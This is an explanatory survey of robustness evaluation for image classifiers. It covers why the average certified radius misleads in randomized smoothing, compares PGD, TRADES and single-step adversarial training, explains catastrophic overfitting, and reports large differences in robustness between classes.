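Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, argue that researchers should stop using the ACR. They first prove that a classifier that always predicts the same class can have an ACR above any chosen value, if the evaluator takes enough samples. With K classes, the most common class includes at least 1/K of the images. On those images p_A is 1, so each has the largest radius that N samples can certify, and

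ACR ≥ (1/K) · σ · Φ⁻¹(α^(1/N))

As N grows, α^(1/N) approaches 1 and the right-hand side grows without limit.

However, a constant classifier's ACR grows extremely slowly with the number of samples. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5 and 100,000 samples per image, it is only 0.19, while real networks reach 0.56 to 0.76. A constant classifier would need more than 10⁵⁰ samples per image to reach 0.76. The theorem is therefore not a practical problem with ten classes, although it shows that a high ACR does not in principle require a useful classifier.

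The problem is more realistic with two equally common classes. Sun and colleagues compare a constant classifier with one that has a p_A of 0.9 for the correct class on every image, using σ = 1 and α = 0.001:

| Samples per image | ACR, constant classifier | ACR, p_A = 0.9 on every image |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The order reverses twice. Up to 200 samples, the ACRs differ by at most 0.021, but above that the constant classifier stays ahead and its lead becomes large. With 100,000 samples, its ACR is about 1.9, roughly 50% higher than the other classifier's, which can never exceed Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28, even though the constant classifier is wrong on half the images and the other is right on all of them.

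Sample sizes vary in practice because certification takes a lot of computation. According to *RRISE* (2026), certifying all 50,000 ImageNet validation images with 100,000 samples each would take more than 1,500 hours on a GPU. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) uses 200 samples to certify language models that detect attacks in network traffic. On one dataset, its median radii are 0.456, 0.913 and 1.826 for σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1. These match the largest radii that 200 samples can certify at α = 0.001. At least half the inputs must have reached that maximum, so the medians reflect the number of samples and the noise level, and don't put an upper limit on the models' robustness.

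Even with a fixed number of samples, the ACR gives very unequal weight to improvements on different images. Raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 lengthens the radius by about 0.7σ. On an image with a p_A of zero, the same gain would require raising it to 0.76. An increase that leaves p_A below 0.5 adds nothing. Near the top of the range, a small increase in p_A can add more than 1,000 times as much to the ACR as the same increase on a harder image. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that high probabilities are not necessarily easy to raise further.

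Sun and colleagues surveyed 13 papers on general-purpose smoothing methods from four leading conferences between 2020 and 2024 to find out how much the field relied on the ACR. Ten of the papers trained or designed their own model and claimed the best results so far. Eight of those ten reported the ACR, and seven of the eight did not improve certified accuracy at every radius. Sun and colleagues conclude that these seven claims rest solely on the ACR. That may be slightly too strong, since a paper could also base its claim on the radii where its method did improve accuracy.

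### A record from neglecting hard images

Sun and colleagues then tested whether a method could raise the ACR by deliberately concentrating on easy images. They started from Gaussian training, the standard method for smoothing, which trains the network on images with random noise. They made three changes:

- After 60 or 70 of the 150 passes through the CIFAR-10 training set, they discarded every image with a p_A below 0.4 or 0.5, depending on σ. This removed 9% of the images at σ = 0.25, 20% at 0.5 and 42% at 1.
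- They showed the network the remaining images more often if their estimated radius was larger.
- They used PGD to redirect the noise towards patterns that the network misclassified, without changing the noise's length. On easy images, random noise rarely causes errors that the network could learn from.

The resulting networks had the highest ACR on CIFAR-10 at all three noise levels, scoring 0.564, 0.760 and 0.844, compared with 0.562, 0.757 and 0.815 for CAT-RS, the previous best method. The lead at σ = 0.25 is uncertain, because three repeated runs averaged only 0.561, but the lead at σ = 1 is far larger than the variation between runs. On ImageNet the method set no records but reproduced 85% to 97% of the progress since Gaussian training.

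The certified accuracies at σ = 0.5 show what the higher averages consist of:

| Training method | ACR | Radius 0 | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gaussian | 0.562 | 68.7% | 57.6% | 45.7% | 23.7% | 9.4% |
| CAT-RS | 0.757 | 62.3% | 56.8% | 50.5% | 38.5% | 27.1% |
| Sun and colleagues | 0.760 | 59.3% | 54.8% | 49.6% | 38.9% | 29.0% |

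The network with the highest ACR is the least accurate of the three at radii of 0 and 0.25. Compared with the Gaussian-trained network, it is 9.4 points less accurate without any perturbation and 19.6 points more accurate at a radius of 1.5. Whether this is an improvement depends on the size of the attacks the network will face. Sun and colleagues give the example of a face recognition system with a high ACR that never learns to recognise certain people.

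Sun and colleagues found the same pattern in the earlier methods they examined, all of which left more images with a p_A close to zero than Gaussian training did. Easy images also had more influence during training. The average gradient from an easy image was 4.28 times as large as that from a hard one in CAT-RS, compared with 0.45 times in Gaussian training. The evidence that the ACR caused this shift is indirect, because most of the methods don't optimise it directly and large certified radii are a reasonable goal in themselves. They agree that the field has made real progress at large radii.

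Their ablation, which tests the three changes separately, also complicates the explanation. Discarding hard images alone didn't noticeably reduce accuracy at radius 0 for σ = 0.25 or 0.5, but lowered it by 4.7 points at σ = 1. Redirecting the noise lowered it by 2 to 5 points at every σ. Much of the loss on hard images therefore seems to come from training harder on easy ones rather than from discarding hard ones.

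### Reporting the distribution instead

Sun and colleagues propose two replacements for the ACR. If everyone uses the same N and α, they recommend reporting the highest certified accuracy that any σ achieves at each radius. If sample sizes differ, they recommend publishing the distribution of p_A, estimated with a large N such as 100,000. This distribution gives the share of images whose p_A is at least p, for each p from 0.5 to 1.

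A reader can convert this distribution into certified accuracy for other settings without running the model again. For example, suppose a user can draw only 100 samples per image, accepts α = 0.01 and wants to certify a radius of 0.5 with σ = 1. An image then needs a p_A of about 0.81. For the network of Sun and colleagues, 31.6% of CIFAR-10 test images reach that value, so the expected certified accuracy is 31.6%.

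By this standard, one model is better than another only if its share is higher at every p. Many pairs of models therefore can't be ranked, which is inconvenient for researchers who need a single ranking. At σ = 0.5, CAT-RS is better than an earlier method called SmoothMix at every p, but the network with the record ACR is the worst of those tested for p below 0.75 and the best only at high values of p.

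The ACR is still in use. *Robust Knowledge Graph Embedding via Denoising* (2025), which deals with models of databases of linked facts, reports the ACR divided by σ to make different noise levels comparable. This removes the direct effect of the noise scale but leaves the mean of Φ⁻¹(p_A) over the correct predictions, which still depends mostly on values of p_A near 1.

Averaging over the cutoff probability p instead of the radius would avoid this imbalance. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) does this, with p spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, to study how certified accuracy falls with fewer samples. It uses the average for a theorem, not to rank models, but the average could also serve as a score. By the same argument as for the area identity, each correctly classified image would contribute 2(p_A − 0.5), so equal increases in p_A above one half would count equally.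 In the two-class example, with exact probabilities, the constant classifier would score 0.5 and the classifier with a p_A of 0.9 would score 0.8.

Averaging over cutoffs instead of radii changes the weight each radius receives. Half of the cutoffs between 0.5 and 1 correspond to radii below 0.67σ, but those radii receive only 18% of the weight in an average over radii up to the usual ceiling of 3.8σ.

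## Comparison with adversarial training

Adversarial training makes a network more robust by training it on perturbed images, which an attack recomputes as the network changes. Researchers who propose another defence usually compare it with an adversarially trained network. Adversarial training takes a lot of computation, so faster versions use a one-step attack such as FGSM. Networks trained this way can have no robustness to stronger attacks and still score well under FGSM. Averaging FGSM scores over perturbation sizes can therefore rank such a network above a much more robust one.

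### One training step

Ordinary training looks for the weights θ that give the lowest average loss on the training images. Adversarial training looks for the weights that give the lowest average of the worst loss within the budget:

min over θ of (1/N) Σᵢ [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, xᵢ + δ, yᵢ) ]

This is a min-max problem, with the attacker's maximisation inside the trainer's minimisation. An exact solution of the inner part is out of reach, so training runs an attack and uses whatever perturbation it finds. One step of training goes as follows:

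1. Take a batch of images, often 128 of them.
2. Hold the weights fixed and run the attack on each image.
3. Compute the loss on the perturbed images and its gradient with respect to the weights.
4. Change the weights a little in the direction that lowers this loss.

One step of adversarial training can make the linear classifier from the FGSM example, with weights (2, −1, 0.5) and no constant, robust on an input where an attack had succeeded. The input (0.4, 0.6, 0.2) scores 0.3. At ε = 0.1, the worst perturbation changes it to (0.3, 0.7, 0.1), which scores −0.05 and is misclassified. The loss, log(1 + e^−score), is 0.72 for the perturbed input. Its gradient with respect to the weights is −0.51 times the perturbed input, so a step with a learning rate of 1 changes the weights to (2.15, −0.64, 0.55). The original input now scores 0.59. The worst perturbation lowers that by 0.1 × 3.35, where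 3.35 is the sum of the weights' absolute values. The score stays positive at 0.25, so the input is now robust at ε = 0.1.

The worst perturbation depends on the weights, so training has to rerun the attack each time it uses an image. If the attack is too weak to find a harmful perturbation, training fits the weights to an easier problem than the one in the formula.

### PGD training, TRADES and single-step training

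The best-known version of adversarial training, from Mądry and colleagues, uses PGD as the attack and cross-entropy as the loss. A typical setting for CIFAR-10 is ten steps of size 2/255 within a budget of 8/255.

TRADES, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019, splits the loss into two parts:

L(f(x), y) + β · max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of KL(f(x) ‖ f(x + δ))

The first part is the ordinary loss on the unaltered image. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the network's probabilities change under the perturbation and doesn't involve the true label. The number β, usually 6 for CIFAR-10, sets the balance between the two.

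Suppose a two-class network gives the true class a probability of 0.9 on the original image and 0.6 on the perturbed one. PGD training uses only the perturbed image, so the loss is 0.51. TRADES adds a clean loss of 0.11 to six times the divergence between the two predictions, which is 0.23, for a total of 1.46. A second network that gives the true class a probability of 0.6 on both images has a loss of 0.51 under either method. The two networks therefore have the same loss under PGD training, but the second has a much lower loss under TRADES because its prediction doesn't change, even though it is less confident on the original image.

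Single-step training keeps the loss of PGD training and replaces the attack with FGSM or a variant of it. Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, trained the same small CIFAR-10 network with each method at ε = 8/255. The table gives the passes through the network per batch and the accuracy averaged over three runs:

| Training method | Forward passes | Backward passes | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
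| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 1 | 1 | 92.94% | 0.00% |
| FGSM | 2 | 2 | 83.80% | 0.00% |
| FGSM with a random start | 2 | 2 | 82.61% | 42.48% |
| PGD, 2 steps | 3 | 3 | 83.78% | 42.30% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 11 | 11 | 79.37% | 46.15% |
| TRADES, 10 steps | 12 | 11 | 78.45% | 46.50% |

By this count, ten-step PGD training takes 5.5 times as much computation as FGSM training. The ratio of running times can be smaller. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) reports that training on CIFAR-10 took 6,954 seconds with PGD and 1,996 seconds with FGSM, a ratio of 3.5.

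### The cost in clean accuracy

Ten-step PGD training lowers clean accuracy by 13.6 points in the table, and TRADES lowers it by 14.5, but both raise accuracy under AutoAttack from zero to about 46%. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on the share of inputs that are attacked. If errors count equally with or without an attack, the PGD-trained network makes fewer overall only when more than 23% of inputs are attacked at 8/255.

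The trade-off between clean and robust accuracy also varies among adversarial training methods. On CIFAR-100, Pan and Yao report 66.79% clean accuracy for SSAT, a single-step method, and 57.62% for their best version of PGD training. Under AutoAttack, accuracy is 18.83% for SSAT and 26.90% for PGD training. Averaging clean and robust accuracy gives 42.8% for SSAT and 42.3% for PGD training, so the less robust network has the slightly higher average.

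### What a fair comparison holds equal

PGD training became the usual baseline largely because it held up in the retests that broke most other defences. It also leaves the trained network with an ordinary structure and usable gradients, so standard attacks work on it as intended. But networks trained with PGD can differ greatly in quality.

Architecture affects both clean and robust accuracy. When Teymourian and colleagues repeated ten-step PGD training on a wider and deeper network, clean accuracy rose by 4 points and accuracy under AutoAttack by 1. Training data can matter too, and Pan and Yao point out that leading models increasingly rely on hundreds of millions of synthetic images. Their own benchmark allows no extra data and fixes the architecture, the optimiser and the number of passes through the training set.

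In Pan and Yao's benchmark, whether fast methods beat PGD training depends on whether PGD training uses weight averaging. This technique keeps a running average of the weights during training and uses it as the final network. It raises PGD training's accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 from 44.33% to 50.49% and lowers clean accuracy by 3 points. All 19 fast methods use weight averaging. Fifteen of them beat the version of PGD training without it, but none beats the version with it. The best fast method, NuAT, comes within 0.4 points of the latter while taking 42% as long, a good result that saves computation but does not improve robustness.

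Methods that nominally train at the same ε, here 8/255, can also allow perturbations of different sizes. FGSM with a random start clips the final perturbation to 8/255. N-FGSM, another single-step method, adds noise of up to 16/255, takes a step of 8/255 and doesn't clip the result, so a pixel value can change by up to 24/255. SORA, the training method that Teymourian and colleagues propose, can also reach 24/255.

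Tuning is harder to equalise. NuAT adds a penalty for differences between the network's outputs on original and perturbed images. Pan and Yao report 14.41% for it on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack. Teymourian and colleagues reduced the penalty's weight from 4 to 1 because training collapsed on datasets with more classes. They measured 22.19% on the same type of network. The two teams' other settings also differed, so the weight may not account for the whole gap.

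Finally, the test should include attacks that training didn't use, because a PGD test alone would overstate the robustness of some fast methods. Under PGD with 50 steps, a single-step method called LIET leads PGD training with averaged weights by 1.8 points, 55.97% to 54.17%, but under AutoAttack it trails by half a point. SSAT scores 13 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD, while PGD training scores less than 4 points lower.

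### Catastrophic overfitting

A network trained with plain FGSM scores zero under AutoAttack because of a failure that Eric Wong, Leslie Rice and Zico Kolter described in 2020. At first the network becomes more robust, much as it would with PGD training. Then its accuracy against PGD attacks collapses, often within one pass through the training set, while its accuracy against FGSM attacks stays high or rises.

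Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, trained a CIFAR-10 network with FGSM and saved the weights every 100 batches. The collapse came after about a fifth of the training. These are the last measurement before it and the first one after:

| Measurement | Before | 100 batches later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clean accuracy | 73% | 80% |
| Accuracy under PGD, 10 steps | 44% | 11% |
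| Alignment of the training attack with PGD | 0.82 | 0.00 |

The last row compares the directions of the two attacks, where 1 is a perfect match. Once the perturbations in training had stopped resembling harmful ones, the network was in effect learning from clean images, which explains why clean accuracy rose. Someone who watched only clean and FGSM accuracy would have thought training was going well.

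A short PGD attack can also miss the collapse. The failed network scored up to 86% accuracy against PGD with three steps of 2/255. Pan warns that comparing models under attacks of different effort can therefore rank them incorrectly.

### Epsilon overfitting

Teymourian and colleagues attribute the collapse to the fixed length of the FGSM step. If every training perturbation has the same size, the network can lower its training loss by changing its output at that one distance from the image, without having to be correct at shorter distances. They call this epsilon overfitting.

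On the earlier loss curve, δ(0.12 − δ), an FGSM step of 0.1 raises the loss by 0.002. Training that always uses this step adjusts the weights to reduce the loss at that distance. If the curve becomes δ(0.08 − δ), the perturbed image has a loss 0.002 lower than the original, so the training attack is now harmless. At a distance of 0.04, however, the loss is still 0.0016 higher than at the original. If a rise of 0.001 is enough to cause an error, the network misclassifies the image at 0.04 even though it classifies it correctly at 0.1.

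In a real network, the decision boundary first bends around the original image and the perturbed one, leaving a curved region between them. A few batches later, the network starts to misclassify images in that region. FGSM steps over the region, but PGD takes smaller steps and reaches it. The problem then reinforces itself, because training on perturbed images that have a lower loss than the originals bends the boundary further.

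If this explanation is right, a network that has overfitted to one step length should do well under FGSM at some budgets and badly at smaller ones. Teymourian and colleagues found this pattern on several datasets. On a CIFAR-10 network trained at 8/255, FGSM accuracy dropped sharply at 2/255 and was high again at 6/255. Training at a larger ε moved the peak to larger budgets. This may also explain the 86% that Pan measured, because three steps of 2/255 move a pixel value by at most six levels from the starting point.

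Pan's experiments instead examine why training doesn't repair the damage. Pan moved the weights in a straight line from a robust set to a collapsed one and measured the network at each step. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level, while accuracy under PGD fell by 69% to 77% of its starting value. Because gradient descent follows the training loss, almost nothing pushed the weights back toward the robust set.

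Other accounts focus on what the network learns. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) treats the FGSM perturbation as a trigger that the network learns to recognise, like the hidden input pattern that controls the output in a backdoor attack. According to *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025), the network forgets features that several classes share. These accounts are compatible with epsilon overfitting, and it is not clear that any of them identifies the root cause.

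### Preventing the collapse

A random start varies the size and direction of the training perturbation. In the first table, this alone raised the score of FGSM training under AutoAttack from 0% to 42.48%. It is not reliable, though, since the same type of network with the same random start scored 0% on CIFAR-100.

SORA adjusts the step length instead. In one dimension, if g is the slope at the starting point and g′ the slope after a step of length α, the best step for a quadratic loss is

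α\* = α / (1 − g′/g)

In the example with δ(0.08 − δ), the slope is 0.08 at the start and −0.12 after a step of 0.1. The formula gives 0.1/(1 + 1.5) = 0.04, exactly where the loss peaks. For images, SORA replaces g′/g with a ratio that combines all the pixel values. Training computes both gradients anyway, so the estimate needs no extra passes. SORA smooths the estimate over recent batches and uses the result as α\* for the next batch. It then draws a separate random step between zero and α\* for each pixel value.

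The evidence for the adaptive step comes mostly from harder datasets. On CIFAR-10, SORA nearly always chose the longest step allowed, and its 43.83% accuracy under AutoAttack was no better than N-FGSM's 43.95%. On PathMNIST, a collection of small images of colorectal tissue, SORA kept 35.54% accuracy and N-FGSM only 1.90%. Ten-step PGD training reached 50.70%, about 15 points more than SORA.

A test of SORA's components on PathMNIST supports part of the explanation. Removing the adaptive step length reduced accuracy under PGD from 45.56% to 17.23%, while removing the separate random steps left it almost unchanged at 45.35%. Choosing the right step length seems to matter much more than varying it from pixel to pixel.

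Pan's remedy is to keep a running average of the weights. In the FGSM run, the averaged weights kept 44% to 46% accuracy under PGD while the current weights' accuracy collapsed. Pan and Yao's benchmark uses averaged weights and keeps the version with the best PGD accuracy on held-out images, which helps explain why FGSM training scores 37.28% under AutoAttack there and zero in *SORA*.

Pan combined a stronger single-step method with a rule that resets the weights to their average whenever accuracy under PGD on held-out images falls more than 8 points below its best. Half of the CIFAR-10 runs without the rule collapsed, but none of the four with it did. Those four averaged 50.45% under AutoAttack, practically the same as PGD training with averaged weights. On CIFAR-100, the method was ahead by 0.25 points with roughly half the computation. But Pan tuned it separately for each dataset and took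 the baseline's results from the earlier benchmark, so such a small lead is weak evidence of which method is better.

### An FGSM average that ranks a defenceless network first

Teymourian and colleagues also tested 12 CIFAR-10 networks at five budgets, from 3/255 to 17/255. All had trained at a nominal 8/255. Two of them show how badly an average can mislead:

| Test ε | FGSM-trained, under FGSM | PGD-trained, under FGSM | FGSM-trained, under PGD | PGD-trained, under PGD |
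| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3/255 | 38.17% | 70.87% | 0.19% | 70.50% |
| 5/255 | 91.33% | 64.14% | 0.04% | 63.10% |
| 9/255 | 58.07% | 50.86% | 0.04% | 45.94% |
| 13/255 | 49.33% | 40.66% | 0.07% | 30.32% |
| 17/255 | 41.18% | 31.47% | 0.04% | 16.96% |
| Mean | 55.6% | 51.6% | 0.08% | 45.4% |

The FGSM-trained network has practically no robustness to PGD at any of the five budgets, but it has the highest mean accuracy under FGSM of all 12 networks. The other 11 have means between 49.5% and 51.7%, so its lead of almost four points would look like a clear advance if only the FGSM means were reported.

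In the FGSM column, accuracy rises from 38.17% at 3/255 to 91.33% at 5/255, a warning sign that the mean hides. True robust accuracy cannot rise with the budget, so it is at most 38.17% at all five budgets. Replacing each accuracy with the lowest measured at that budget or any smaller one lowers the network's mean from 55.6% to 38.2%. The PGD-trained network's mean stays at 51.6% because its accuracy falls with each increase in budget. This correction requires no further attacks and ranks the two networks correctly, though 38.2% is still far too high.

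The warning depends on the choice of budgets. If the evaluators had started at 5/255, the FGSM-trained network's accuracy would have fallen steadily from 91.33% to 41.18%, like an ordinary robustness curve. Its mean would have been 60.0%, compared with 46.8% for the PGD-trained network. The 91.33% would still have been suspicious, because FGSM-trained networks of this type average 83.80% on unaltered images, and accuracy under attack should not exceed clean accuracy.

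Adding PGD to the average helps only partly. The mean accuracy over both attacks and all five budgets is 27.8% for the FGSM-trained network and 48.5% for the PGD-trained one. This ranks the networks correctly, but a mean of 27.8% makes the FGSM-trained network look weakly defended when it has no defence. Its per-image worst-case accuracy is at most 0.19% at every budget.

FGSM averages also understate the differences between networks that haven't collapsed. ATAS, a single-step method that gives each image its own step length, averages 50.0% under FGSM, and TRADES averages 51.1%. Under PGD they average 38.9% and 45.7%, so the gap grows from about one point to almost seven.

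### Equal means, different curves

PGD is the appropriate attack for comparing PGD training with TRADES, and here the mean hides something less dramatic:

| Test ε | PGD training | TRADES | Lead of PGD training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3/255 | 70.50% | 69.05% | 1.45 |
| 5/255 | 63.10% | 61.16% | 1.94 |
| 9/255 | 45.94% | 45.87% | 0.07 |
| 13/255 | 30.32% | 32.59% | −2.27 |
| 17/255 | 16.96% | 20.05% | −3.09 |
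| Mean | 45.4% | 45.7% | −0.4 |

PGD training does better than TRADES at small budgets and worse at large ones, and the two are level at about 9/255, just above the budget used in training. Averaging across budgets hides this and makes the choice between the methods seem hardly to matter. The differences at the smallest and largest budgets are probably real, since accuracy under PGD at 8/255 varied by only about 0.1 points between runs of each method.

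TRADES has a slightly higher mean only because of its results at the largest budgets. Without 17/255, PGD training leads by 52.5% to 52.2%. Without 13/255 as well, it leads by 59.8% to 58.7%. Some CIFAR-10 images already lose their original class at 8/255, so there is a case for giving the largest budgets less weight, which favours PGD training. TRADES is the better choice for a user who still expects larger perturbations.

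In the 2020 comparison by Dong and colleagues, a TRADES network scored 8.5 points higher at 8/255 than a PGD-trained network from a different team. With the same architecture and similar training settings, the two methods differ by 0.07 points at 9/255. Much of the earlier gap may therefore have had causes other than TRADES.

ATAS is a more extreme case. At 3/255 it has the highest accuracy under PGD of all 12 networks, 74.26%, 3.8 points more than PGD training. At 17/255 its accuracy is 6.21%, nearly 11 points less than PGD training. Its clean accuracy is also high, at 87.25%. A user who faces only very small perturbations would reject ATAS based on its mean of 38.9%, although it is the best of the 12 for that purpose.

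### When the test budget exceeds the training budget

Adversarial training gives some protection beyond the ε it used, 8/255. The PGD-trained network keeps 30.32% accuracy at 13/255 and 16.96% at 17/255, about twice its training ε. Its accuracy falls by 4.3 points per level between 5/255 and 9/255, 3.9 between 9/255 and 13/255, and 3.3 after that, with no sudden drop past 8/255. Risse and colleagues did find a change of slope at the training ε on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. A small change at 8/255 could go unnoticed here because the measurements are four levels apart.

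Training at the larger budget works better if that is where the attacks will be. Teymourian and colleagues trained SORA at four values of ε. The last column estimates how a SORA network trained at 8/255 would do at each budget, by drawing straight lines between the five test budgets (the figure at 8/255 is a direct measurement):

| ε | Clean accuracy, trained at this ε | PGD accuracy, trained at this ε | PGD accuracy, trained at 8/255 |
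| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4/255 | 87.85% | 66.86% | about 66% |
| 8/255 | 79.90% | 48.64% | 48.64% |
| 12/255 | 72.18% | 37.32% | about 32% |
| 16/255 | 67.66% | 27.12% | about 18% |

Training at ε = 16/255 instead of 8/255 raises robust accuracy against 16/255 attacks by about 9 points but lowers clean accuracy by 12 points. A training ε of 8/255 is too large for attacks at 4/255, since it lowers clean accuracy by 8 points without improving robust accuracy.

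Methods that let their training perturbations exceed the nominal budget have a hidden advantage in such tests. N-FGSM, SORA and AAER have the highest accuracy of the fast methods at 17/255, between 14.1% and 14.2%. None of them clips its training perturbations to 8/255; AAER doesn't because it builds on N-FGSM. FGSM with a random start, which does clip them, has 10.64% accuracy. The gap looks like the usual effect of a larger training budget, though the methods also differ in other ways.

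Larger training budgets also make catastrophic overfitting more likely. MultiGrad, which changes a pixel value only if several random starts agree on the direction, had 36.65% accuracy under PGD when trained at 12/255 but 0.00% at 16/255. Its clean accuracy rose slightly, from 73.50% to 74.87%. A single-step method's results at one training budget may therefore not reveal that it fails at a larger one.

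### Single-step fine-tuning

Single-step training appears to be much safer when the network is already robust. In *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?*, Zhao and Bagchi (2025) took large networks adversarially trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned them on five smaller datasets with either plain FGSM or seven-step PGD. FGSM never caused catastrophic overfitting at ε = 4/255 or 8/255. But a smaller network that they trained from scratch with FGSM at 8/255 ended with almost no accuracy under PGD.

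On a Swin transformer, a network that processes an image as a grid of patches, FGSM fine-tuning took a quarter as long as PGD fine-tuning. It gave slightly higher clean accuracy but lower accuracy under PGD, by an average of 0.39 points at 4/255 and 1.39 points at 8/255. At 8/255, the drop ranged from 0.11 to 2.73 points, depending on the dataset and on which weights were tuned.

The usual remedies for catastrophic overfitting did not improve robustness on one dataset at 8/255. Plain FGSM training averaged 53.68% accuracy under PGD, and adding a random start gave 53.28%. Adding a penalty that keeps gradients aligned within the perturbation budget also gave 53.68% but took 51% longer.

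When Zhao and Bagchi tuned all the weights on that dataset, however, FGSM began to overfit at 12/255. At 16/255 it was 10 points less robust than PGD, and at 24/255 neither method worked. When they tuned only the final layer, FGSM stayed stable up to 32/255. They suspect that keeping most of the weights fixed stops the network from reaching a solution that resists only FGSM attacks. FGSM was still almost 6 points less robust than PGD at 32/255, because one long step finds weaker perturbations than several short ones.

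Most of these results are the highest PGD accuracy reached on the test set during fine-tuning. A peak can hide a later collapse, so the accuracy curves over time are better evidence of stability. Zhao and Bagchi also ran AutoAttack on 1,000 images from each of two datasets, and FGSM fine-tuning trailed PGD fine-tuning by an average of 0.1 to 0.5 points. This makes it unlikely that FGSM fine-tuning merely produced networks that resist short PGD attacks. The saving of three quarters applies only to fine-tuning and excludes the adversarial training on ImageNet that must come first.

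## Differences between classes, images and training runs

A robustness score can hide large differences between classes, images and training runs, even when the attack is strong and the budget is sensible. A CIFAR-10 network with 51% robust accuracy may withstand the attack on 74% of the images in one class and only 23% in another.

### The weakest class

The robust accuracy of a class is the share of its images that the network still classifies correctly under attack. If every class has the same number of test images, the overall score is the mean of the class scores, so a high score on one class can offset a low score on another.

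Pethick, Chrysos and Cevher (2023) measured how much robustness differs between classes in *Revisiting adversarial training for the worst-performing class*. They trained a ResNet-18, a common small network, with seven-step PGD at 8/255 and attacked it with twenty steps.

| Dataset | Clean, average | Clean, worst class | PGD, average | PGD, worst class |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 82.4% | 63.3% | 51.4% | 23.5% |
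| CIFAR-100 | 56.3% | 6.0% | 28.2% | 0.0% |
| STL-10 | 70.2% | 37.3% | 36.9% | 5.9% |

On CIFAR-100, the attack caused every test image in at least one class to be misclassified. On CIFAR-10, AutoAttack reduced accuracy on the worst class to 12.6%, about half its accuracy under PGD.

*Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training* (Tian, Kuang and colleagues, 2021) gives results on each CIFAR-10 class for a larger network trained with the method of Mądry and colleagues. The perturbations in the transfer attack come from an undefended network.

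| Class | Transfer attack | FGSM | PGD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Automobile | 87.7% | 81.2% | 71.6% |
| Truck | 86.4% | 78.5% | 66.8% |
| Airplane | 84.5% | 73.7% | 63.8% |
| Ship | 87.6% | 78.5% | 63.1% |
| Horse | 82.9% | 72.5% | 59.5% |
| Frog | 86.3% | 73.9% | 57.4% |
| Bird | 71.0% | 51.9% | 39.1% |
| Dog | 69.2% | 49.4% | 38.6% |
| Deer | 78.9% | 54.2% | 36.7% |
| Cat | 68.3% | 41.5% | 25.3% |
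| All classes | 80.2% | 65.5% | 52.1% |

The gap between the best and worst class is 19 points under the transfer attack, 40 under FGSM and 46 under PGD. A weak attack therefore understates the differences between classes and overstates the average. Tian and colleagues conclude that stronger attacks gain mostly on the vulnerable classes. The table supports this only loosely, since moving from FGSM to PGD lowers accuracy by 16 points for cats and 10 for automobiles, but also by 16.5 for frogs and only 11 for dogs.

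A network trained with hypersphere embedding is a clearer example. This variant of adversarial training produces unusually even probabilities. When Tian and colleagues multiplied the network's scores by 50 before computing the loss, PGD became much stronger and overall accuracy fell from 60.7% to 50.4%. The original attack had been failing mainly on a few classes. Accuracy on deer fell from 47.9% to 23.0%, while accuracy on horses fell by less than four points.

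The gap between classes exists on easy and hard datasets alike. It was 6 points on MNIST, where overall robust accuracy was above 95%, and reached 80 points among twelve randomly chosen ImageNet classes. The usual ImageNet validation set has only 50 images per class, so each class score is imprecise, but chance alone would rarely produce a gap close to that size.

*Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that a CIFAR-10 network trained with standard adversarial training has 52.1% average accuracy under PGD and 24.2% in its worst class. These figures are almost the same as those from 2023.

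Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026), in *GF-Score*, looked for the same pattern in 22 RobustBench models without running any attacks. Their score for each image is 1.25 times the gap between the probabilities of the true class and the most probable wrong class, or zero if the model is wrong. Cats had the lowest average score in 13 of the 17 CIFAR-10 models, and automobiles the highest in 10. Models with higher overall scores tended to have larger gaps between classes.

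Shah and colleagues describe the score as a certified lower bound on the smallest harmful perturbation, but it depends on the scale of the network's outputs. If that scale is large enough, every correctly classified image scores about 1.25, even one right next to the decision boundary. The score is therefore better read as a measure of confidence. The link between high average scores and large gaps between classes may also be partly arithmetic, because doubling every class's score doubles both the average and the gap.

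### Why some classes are weaker

The same classes tend to be weak in very different networks. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*, Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020) preregistered their experiments and compared how each class deviated from the average in different networks. On a scale where 1 means an identical pattern, every pair of CIFAR-10 architectures scored above 0.93. Changing the optimiser, the learning-rate schedule or the weight penalty left the similarity above 0.97. CIFAR-10 has the same number of training images in every class, so neither a shortage of examples nor the choice of network explains why networks do badly on cats.

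Benz and colleagues suggest that a class is weak when it looks much like another class. Tian and colleagues' results fit this explanation. A TRADES network they tested correctly classified 710 of 1,000 test images of cats before the attack and 262 under it. It classified 88 of the 1,000 as dogs before the attack and 254 under it. It confused animals with vehicles much less often.

Tian and colleagues tested whether cats' similarity to dogs explains their weakness to attack by removing dogs from the training set and retraining the network. The attack had made the original network classify 200 cat images as dogs. The new network was robust on 119 of those images. The attack still succeeded on the other 81, so the similarity explains much of the weakness but not all of it.

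An image's background also affects robustness. Tian and colleagues replaced the background of every cat image with plain white. This raised accuracy on cats under attack from 26.2% to 40.3%, but raised accuracy without an attack only from 71.0% to 74.2%. They changed only the cat images. If the network has learned to associate white backgrounds with cats, giving dog images a white background could make it mistake more dogs for cats.

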